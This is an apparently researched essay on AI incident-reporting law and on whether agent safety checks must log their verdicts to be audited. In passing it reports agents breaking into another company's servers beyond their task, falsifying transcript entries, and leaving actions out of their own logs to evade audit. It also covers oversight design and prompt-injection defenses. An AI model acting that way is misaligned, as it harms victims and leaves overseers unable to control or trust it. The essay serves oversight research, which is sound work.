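- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind of incident concerns safety checks directly and doesn't require an injury. To detect it, a developer needs records that the model can't alter. But the developer could complete the report without reading any decision records, because it only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident arose from internal use.

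A stronger duty to record may come from a developer's own safety framework. SB 53 makes it a violation for the largest developers not to follow the frameworks they publish, so if a developer promises in its framework to log every verdict, that promise becomes enforceable. But developers write their own frameworks, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. A shorter deadline informs authorities sooner but leaves developers less time to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's investigators could have reported a break-in within three days of tracing it to their agents, but METR's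 analysis of the transcripts took much longer.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could improve decision records more than any reporting deadline, because an auditor can ask for a sample of verdicts when nothing has gone wrong. Their value depends on how auditors interpret the job, since one who only compares the published framework with the company's written procedures may never ask whether the filter keeps a log.

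State officials can also demand records under older powers. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### An incident on day 0, noticed on day 20

Suppose it is 2028 and an employer in the EU uses a recruiting agent. On day 0 the agent rejects 40 applicants because their CVs mention parental leave. This breaches EU law on equal treatment and therefore counts as a serious incident. Nobody notices until day 20, when one of them complains and the employer investigates.

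The employer must tell the provider at once. If it does so on day 20, the provider's report is due by day 35. If it waits until day 28, the provider's safe course is still to report by day 35, a week later, rather than by day 43. The 15 days can run from the deployer's awareness, and the phrase "where applicable" doesn't make clear when they do.

The deadlines in the table apply if the incident meets each rule's conditions and the responsible company both learns of it and recognises it as reportable on day 20. The deadlines would differ for other harms or under other laws.

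| Rule and type of incident | Clock starts | First report due | What the company must reconstruct by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, breach of fundamental rights | Day 20 | Day 35 | That the system caused the breach, or probably did; details can follow |
| Article 73, death | Day 20 | Day 30 | The same, or a suspicion that the system caused the death |
| Article 73, critical infrastructure | Day 20 | Day 22 | The same as for a breach of rights |
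| Code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | Day 20 | Day 25 | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved and response; the root cause can follow |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Day 20 | Day 35 | Date, why it qualifies, a plain description, whether it arose from internal use |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | Day 20 | Day 23 | Enough to establish that an incident occurred and describe it |

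The start of the 72-hour reporting period may be disputed. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that notices something odd on day 20 and takes four days to decide what it was would have until day 27 to report it. OpenAI's June alert, after which staff let the run continue, is a real example of this difficulty. A stored record of who saw an alert and what they concluded would help establish when a company became aware of an incident.

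Retention can matter more than the reporting deadline. If a provider holds the only full copy of the recruiting agent's inputs and deletes it after 30 days, the copy will be gone five days before the report is due. The employer has ten days from the complaint to have it preserved. The six-month log will still exist and may show that the agent rejected the 40 applicants, but it can show why a fairness check let the rejections through only if the provider considered that check's verdicts relevant events.

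Every deadline in the table starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that keeps poor records may learn of one late, or never, without missing a deadline. If the applicant had complained on day 200 instead, the report would have been due on day 215, and the employer could lawfully have deleted the log already. The logging duties are meant to offset this by helping companies notice problems sooner, but they can't do so for verdicts that no one has to log.

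### Models that were never released

A research model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Article 55's duties apply only once a provider has placed a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, so they may not cover this model. The act's definition supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

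However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It cites Recital 97 of the act, which makes an exception for internal use only if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, the use doesn't affect people's rights, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. A highly capable model fails the last condition, so the exception doesn't apply. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the EU, so an unreleased model that a company's staff in Dublin use for their daily work is probably covered.

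This route is much weaker for the Hugging Face case. A cybersecurity test is more like research than like putting a system into service for its intended purpose. If the test ran outside the EU, it also wasn't the provider's own use in the EU. Recitals, moreover, guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't create duties themselves.

The other model in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by July, Article 55 clearly covered it, which would make it easier to argue that the incident was reportable. That argument would not apply to a future incident involving only an unreleased model.

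Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to file its serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that it may not have. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

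The narrow reading is reasonable for tests whose effects stay inside the laboratory, because the AI Act is largely a law about products and developers need room to test dangerous abilities before release without reporting every alarming result. It is not reasonable once an agent breaks into another company's servers, since the victim's loss is the same whether or not the model was for sale. SB 53 handles this better because it binds developers from the training stage and requires the report to state whether internal use was involved. But its definitions are narrow in another way, because a break-in that injures nobody is reportable only if it fits another category, such as catastrophic risk or deception of the developer.

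### Incident reports designed for agents

Existing forms suit a system that receives one input and returns one output, but an incident involving an agent may include hundreds of steps, several other agents and a memory that changes along the way. Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of what a report on an agent security incident should contain. Their list builds on the incident analysis of Ezell and colleagues and adds memory reads and writes, trust boundaries between components, and messages between agents.

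Many items on the list cover both what the design allowed and what happened in the incident. A report would give the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, with their arguments and responses. It would also give the planned and actual arrangement of agents, and how much autonomy the agent was allowed and how much it exercised. For example, an agent may have permission to deploy code unaided, even though a person approved the deployment in the incident. Investigators need both accounts because an agent that exceeded its design needs a different fix from one that stayed within a bad design.

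Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that a log of human approval may show only that a user clicked on a certain region of a web page. To be useful in a report, that entry has to be translated into "the user clicked the approve button", and doing this reliably is still a research problem.

Their list has no separate entry for a check's verdict, the rule it applied or that rule's version. The Singapore guidance omits these too. They do mention classifiers that guard an agent among the components a report should account for, and a blocked call may also appear in the tool responses or the agent's reasoning text. But if a classifier silently allowed a call, that decision could be missing from a report that filled in every field. Adding the verdict, rule and version would fix this and lengthen the report very little, since the list already includes far bulkier material.

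Proposals differ on how much companies should have to disclose. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Pustozerova and colleagues are more cautious, because an attacker could target a company to force its secrets into a mandatory incident report, or could design an attack that the required fields don't capture. They therefore separate the evidence a company should log from the part it should disclose. They suggest that standardised reports use broad categories instead of free text, with more detail for courts and for researchers who need to reproduce an incident. Categories that are too broad would hide differences between incidents, and rare combinations of narrow ones could identify the company.

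Critics also object that Article 73 requires a report only when one of its listed harms occurs, not whenever a system is compromised. A flaw like EchoLeak, which let an outsider extract data from Copilot, need not be reported under it unless the flaw causes one of those harms. As a model for wider reporting, they point to European aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Authorities remove identifying details, and people who report in good faith are protected from punishment. Under a similar scheme, an employer could report, before any applicant complained, that its fairness check had been down for a week.

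## Should a check be allowed to act if it cannot be audited?

AI laws leave most companies free to run checks that store no verdicts. People who want a stricter rule may mean any of three claims, and each needs its own argument:

- Duty to record: every check should keep a record of its verdicts.
- Condition for credit: nobody should count a check as a safeguard, before a regulator or in a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe), unless an outsider can audit it.
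- Condition for acting: a check should neither allow nor block anything unless it can record the verdict.

Suppose the filter that stopped the bookkeeper's first draft kept no log. Under the duty to record, the company should add one. Under the condition for credit, the company may keep the filter running but may not cite it as protection. Under the condition for acting, the company must switch the filter off until it has a working log.

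### Who holds which claim

Requiring checks to keep records has the widest support. Nian and colleagues want an explanation for every blocked action, a trace of every allowed one, and the origin of every human override. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposed system for approving agents' actions, keeps a ledger of refused and escalated requests as well as approved ones. The ledger serves only as evidence, and a separate token lets approved actions run. Tallam traces the idea of keeping records to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic principles of secure design, which include reliably recording any break-in the system can't prevent.

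Zhao (2026) makes the clearest case for the condition for credit in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Zhao also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, so the two works are not independent. In that earlier paper, Nian and colleagues ask only that anyone who claims an agent is safe or ready for use publish an "Auditability Card", which answers six questions about the agent's records. A developer could disclose that it keeps no records and still make the claim. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) goes a little further and argues that a developer who uses the word "verified" should state who or what did the verifying, on what evidence, how separate the verifier was from the agent, and when the verification ended.

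Fewer people say a check must be auditable before it can act, and most of them apply this only to actions the check allows. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) requires the system to deny any action that lacks evidence from outside the agent. Tallam requires a record of every action carried out. Shaw's rule, "no decision without a record", is the broadest because it also covers decisions to block an action. Shaw points out that databases have worked this way for decades, saving a change to disk before confirming it.

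Even Shaw's system, Oathpost, stops some calls without recording them. Each of its server processes accepts at most 64 requests at once and rejects any more with an error, which it doesn't record. If the agent is set to fail closed, that error stops the call. No design can avoid this entirely, because when the recorder is down, a waiting call either runs or doesn't, and neither outcome is recorded. Requiring a record is therefore workable only in Muruaga's form, as a condition for allowing a call rather than for acting at all. That form also makes sense because an unrecorded allow is more dangerous than an unrecorded block.

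Others reject the condition even for allowed actions. According to Shaw, the designers of NovaFabric, a system that records agents' runs, hold that recording must never stall the agent, so they let the system drop events when the log server is unreachable. An IETF draft recommends that hooks that only observe should generally fail open. This is reasonable for a component that only observes, but harder to defend for a check that a company relies on to stop payments.

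### The argument from accountability

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They reason that a system is accountable only if an auditor can reach a complete and trustworthy finding about it, and auditable if it supplies the evidence for that finding. Each of the five dimensions of auditability supplies one part of the finding, so if any is missing, the finding is incomplete or untrustworthy.

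The paper's argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from its definitions. With those definitions filled in, the conclusion is that nobody can determine compliance without whatever makes it possible to determine compliance. Few people would dispute that, and a company can't use it to decide how much to record.

The paper also has a stricter definition, under which a run is auditable only if seven scores reach thresholds that the deployer sets. The conclusion is no longer trivial under this definition, but it can be false. Suppose a company requires 90% of relevant actions to appear in the record, and a run fails because only 70% do. If the entries about the bookkeeper's email are among that 70%, an auditor can still establish that the manager approved it. The manager might also admit it, but the formal version excludes admissions because it requires the auditor to decide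 from the record alone.

The link is weaker still under a different definition of accountability, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) takes from research on government. Under this definition, a party is accountable to a forum, such as a court or an electorate, if the forum can demand information, discuss it and impose sanctions. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let four of 25 elected barons bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force. The barons had to hear of an offence before they could act on it, but they didn't need an audit trail.

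By this standard, a regulator could ask the company why a customer's payment history leaked, learn that no record exists, and fine the company for not having one. The company would be accountable even though its filter was not auditable. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the filter, the rule or the manager was at fault, so the fine would give the company a reason to improve without showing it what to fix.

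The argument therefore supports a duty to keep records, both to find out what went wrong and to decide whom to fine. It doesn't support barring a check from acting unless it can be audited, and Nian and colleagues don't claim that it does. Switching off a filter that keeps no log means that more emails go out, none of them has a verdict, and the record is still missing.

### Why an unrecorded check earns no credit

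Zhao makes a stronger argument for the condition for credit, using the case of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before anyone can check this, the firm has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for judging the claim. The result is a narrower claim, such as that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had already approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. An auditor can find this claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

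One email is enough to contradict the claim. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation for an email to a press address, but the server that issues permissions had no permission on record for that email. If the server's log is complete, the claim is false, whatever the user meant by clicking.

Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out violations that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this with two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails A and B, both with permission. In the second, it also sends C without permission and leaves C out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same finding in both. That finding has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first. Signing the log doesn't help,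 because C was never in it. The auditor needs a record from someone outside the team that runs the agent, such as the operator of the mail gateway.

The same reasoning applies to a filter that stores nothing, since a month without violations looks the same as a month in which the filter was off.

Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. However, Zhao has not tested the full method, and the proofs assume that the agent's side may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. The falsified transcript entries in the Hugging Face case suggest that this assumption is too generous. If an agent can invent actions, an auditor also needs outside evidence before finding a claim contradicted.

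Getting from "undecidable" to "earns no credit" requires deciding who bears the burden of proof when a record lacks the needed information, which Zhao leaves open. The answer should depend on who is asking for what. A developer with a safety case wants others to trust its system, so doubt should count against the developer. When a regulator wants to punish a company for a violation, doubt normally counts in the company's favour. A company can therefore lose credit for a safeguard because a record is missing, even though the missing record doesn't prove that the company broke a rule.

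### What goes wrong when nobody can review the blocks

The strongest argument for letting only auditable checks act is that checks can themselves cause harm. If a filter wrongly blocks an employee's invoice, the employee may see only an error message. The employee can complain, but neither they nor the colleague who handles the complaint can show what the filter read or which rule it applied, so the filter will probably block the next invoice too.

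Without an audit trail, no one can show that the same rules applied to everybody. An administrator could exempt the sales team from a rule on Tuesday and restore it on Friday, and staff in other teams would have no evidence of it. Outsiders can test for unequal treatment to some extent. Kun describes studies in which two testers, alike in all but one respect such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare the responses. Staff could similarly test the filter by sending the same email from two accounts, but the results would not show how it treated them last month.

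The lack of an audit trail harms measurement most. In an invented example, two companies' filters each blocked 200 emails last month. The first company kept records, and a review finds that 60 of the 200 blocks (30%) were wrong, 45 of them because one rule mistook long invoice numbers for account numbers. With that rule fixed, the same traffic would produce 155 blocks, of which 15 (just under 10%) would be wrong. The second company has only the total, so it can't tell whether its filter was wrong five times or 150 times, and it has no list of blocks from which to find any faulty rule.

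The first company doesn't have to review every block. If it reviews 50 chosen at random and finds 15 wrong, the true share of wrong blocks is probably between about 20% and 40%, which is precise enough to justify looking for a cause.

Records of allowed calls also matter. If the first company's agents made 10,000 harmless calls that month, 60 wrong blocks are an error rate of 0.6%. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure even though three in ten of its blocks were mistakes. A company can see that both figures describe the same filter only if it knows how many harmless calls were made and how many calls were blocked.

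### When an unrecorded check is still better than none

These harms are real, but they have to be weighed against the leaks that the filter prevents. Suppose each leak would cost the second company €500 and each wrong block costs it €100 in delay. If x of the 200 blocks were wrong, the benefit of the filter in euros is:

500 × (200 − x) − 100x = 100,000 − 600x

This is positive unless at least 167 blocks, about 83%, were wrong. In general, if a leak does harm h and a wrong block does harm c, blocking does more good than harm as long as the share of wrong blocks is below h/(h + c). The second company doesn't know its share, but only a very bad filter would be wrong five times out of six, so switching its filter off because it keeps no log would probably make things worse.

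The answer changes when wrong blocks are expensive. If the filter holds up payments with deadlines and each wrong block costs €1,000, the limit falls to a third of all blocks, or 66 of the 200. The first company, with 60 wrong blocks, is just below the limit and knows what to repair, but the second can't tell whether its filter does more good than harm. The argument for switching off unrecorded checks is therefore strongest where a block can itself do serious damage, for example by delaying a wage payment or a medical order.

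Supporters of letting a check act only if it can be audited could reply that most companies would add a log rather than switch their filters off, since the figures for Aegis suggest that a check can record its verdicts within milliseconds. This is a good argument for a legal duty to add logs by a deadline, but it doesn't justify stopping a useful filter on the day its log fails.

A company can also gather the evidence before a new check starts blocking anything. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a system with an "observe" mode, in which the check records its decision on each call but lets every call proceed. After a month in this mode, the company could review what the check would have blocked and calculate the share of mistakes. Real leaks also get through during that month, so the method suits a new check better than one that already protects something.

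### Dashboards, prevention and better models

Some critics think that even a duty to record is too much, and one view is that monitoring dashboards are already enough. In the invented example, though, a dashboard would show both companies the same figure of 200 blocks. Nian and colleagues note that a survey of 17 monitoring tools for agents acknowledged that links between steps may be missing. A monitoring tool that stores inputs, rules and approvals and protects them from changes keeps decision records, so in that case the disagreement is only about what to call it.

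A more serious objection is that preventing harm matters more than explaining it afterwards. Muruaga tested prevention by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into an agent's run, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions, and measuring whether the surrounding checks stopped it. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks, the checks cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero. Limits on what the agent could do and which actions it could combine stopped these attacks, and would have done so without a log.

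Nian and colleagues answer that blocking doesn't remove the need for records, and that a check in the path of every call is well placed to write them. This is a good answer to someone who wants blocking without records, but it doesn't help a company that has to choose between them during an outage, when prevention should come first. Muruaga's results also give a reason to want both. In two test settings, the agents' success at their proper tasks fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points, presumably in part because the checks stopped legitimate steps. Anyone trying to reverse some of that loss would start with a list of the blocked calls.

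Other critics expect records to matter less as developers align models better with what users want. Nian and colleagues reply that many failures come from outside the model, such as from tools, changing services and human approvals. They add that even a perfectly aligned model cannot be audited in a system that keeps poor records. They are right, but they leave out how better models affect the check itself.

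Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful calls (an invented figure) and wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless ones, as Aegis did in its developers' test.

| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (older model) | 90 | 119 | 57% |
| 10 (better model) | 9 | 120 | 93% |

The filter hasn't changed, but with the better model almost all of its blocks are mistakes. If each leak costs €500 and each wrong block costs €100, the filter saves far more than it costs with the older model, but with the newer one it costs €12,000 and prevents only €4,500 of damage. Without records, nobody would notice that the filter now costs more than it saves, because the number of blocks would fall only from 209 to 129. Reviewing blocks therefore becomes more important as models improve, even though there is less need to investigate leaks.

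### Records that nobody acts on

The strongest objection to the accountability argument is that records are useful but not enough. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audits of AI systems from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by regulators, journalists, law firms and others. They conclude that only some audits led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban. Auditors who have no contract with a company typically struggle to get the information they need, and the company may retaliate against them. Auditors with a contract get better access, but the company often selects and pays them.

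Ananny and Crawford's 2018 article *Seeing without knowing* questions the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. *Transparent to whom* adds that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience. Kun holds that there is no accountability without sanctions.

OpenAI staff let the run continue after the June 2026 alert, which fits this criticism. More complete records would have helped later investigators, but they would not have stopped anything unless someone with the authority to intervene had read them and decided to act.

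Defenders of record-keeping can accept all of this, since they claim only that a proper investigation needs records, not that records guarantee justice. But the objection does expose a weakness in the condition for credit as companies are likely to apply it. A company could build a flawless log, show it to a regulator as proof of good oversight, and never read it. To earn credit, a check should therefore have a named person who reviews a sample of its verdicts and can change its rules, and a way for outsiders to get the records that concern them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes a view for affected people that shows the action involving them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. The customer whose payment history leaked could use such a view to demand a remedy, but could not do so with an internal log.

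### Recorders in cars, aircraft and lorries

Other industries have long made recorders a condition of operation. The closest parallel is UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, which covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver can switch this mode on only if the car's data storage system for automated driving is working. That system records the time whenever the car takes over or gives back control, asks the driver to step in, or makes an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation doesn't require camera images, so the record can show who was driving but often not why the car acted as it did.

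A car needs a working recorder before it may drive itself, but automatic emergency braking falls under a different UN regulation, which does not require one. In effect, regulators require a record for allowing an action but not for blocking one.

These cars reached the road despite the requirement. Germany approved the first one, a Mercedes, in December 2021, and an amendment later raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. German traffic law also obliges the car's owner to let people with a claim after an accident have the data they need, and it requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The duty to share data answers part of the objection about records that nobody can use. Too few of the cars are on the road to show whether the recorders have made them safer.

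Aviation has rules for flying with a failed flight recorder. In the United States, operators other than airlines may finish a flight as planned if a recorder stops working after take-off. They may also fly without it for up to 15 days during repairs, provided that they record the failure in the maintenance log and post a notice for the pilot.

A recorder doesn't guarantee that the evidence survives. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and investigators found that it had recorded over the event before anyone secured it. That May, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

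Lorries in the EU carry a tachograph, which records driving and rest times. If it breaks, the driver writes the times down by hand, and the company must have it repaired during the journey if the lorry won't be back within a week. Some drivers cheated by holding a magnet to the sensor, which made a moving lorry appear to be standing still. Since 2019, tachographs in new lorries have also had to record the vehicle's position by satellite, which makes this cheating easier to detect. The satellite data is a second source of evidence that the driver does not control, and Zhao recommends the same kind of source for agents.

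A company could allow a similar short, documented grace period for an agent's low-risk tools. An agent can send thousands of emails in the hours it may take a pilot to land after a recorder fails, so its grace period should be much shorter than an aircraft's or include a limit on the number of calls.

### The missing comparison

None of this shows that recording verdicts leads to fewer leaks or fewer wrong blocks, because Zhao, Shaw, and Nian and colleagues don't compare outcomes with and without such records. Shaw measured whether records survive a breakdown, but didn't test the same faults on the common design that answers first and records later. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system.

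Research on police body cameras is a reason not to take the benefit for granted. Washington, DC, randomly assigned cameras among more than 2,000 officers, and those with cameras used force and drew complaints about as often as those without. A camera may change an officer's behaviour for reasons that don't apply to software such as a mail filter, but the result fits the view of Birhane and colleagues that evidence changes little unless someone acts on it.

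A company with many teams could test what reviewing its filter's records achieves. It would divide the teams at random, let reviewers read the verdicts for one half and correct that half's rules, and compare wrong blocks and leaks between the halves after three months. The filter would have to record its verdicts for both halves, with the unreviewed half's records sealed until the end, so that mistakes could be counted in each. The trial could not include a group with no records, since that group's results would be unknown.
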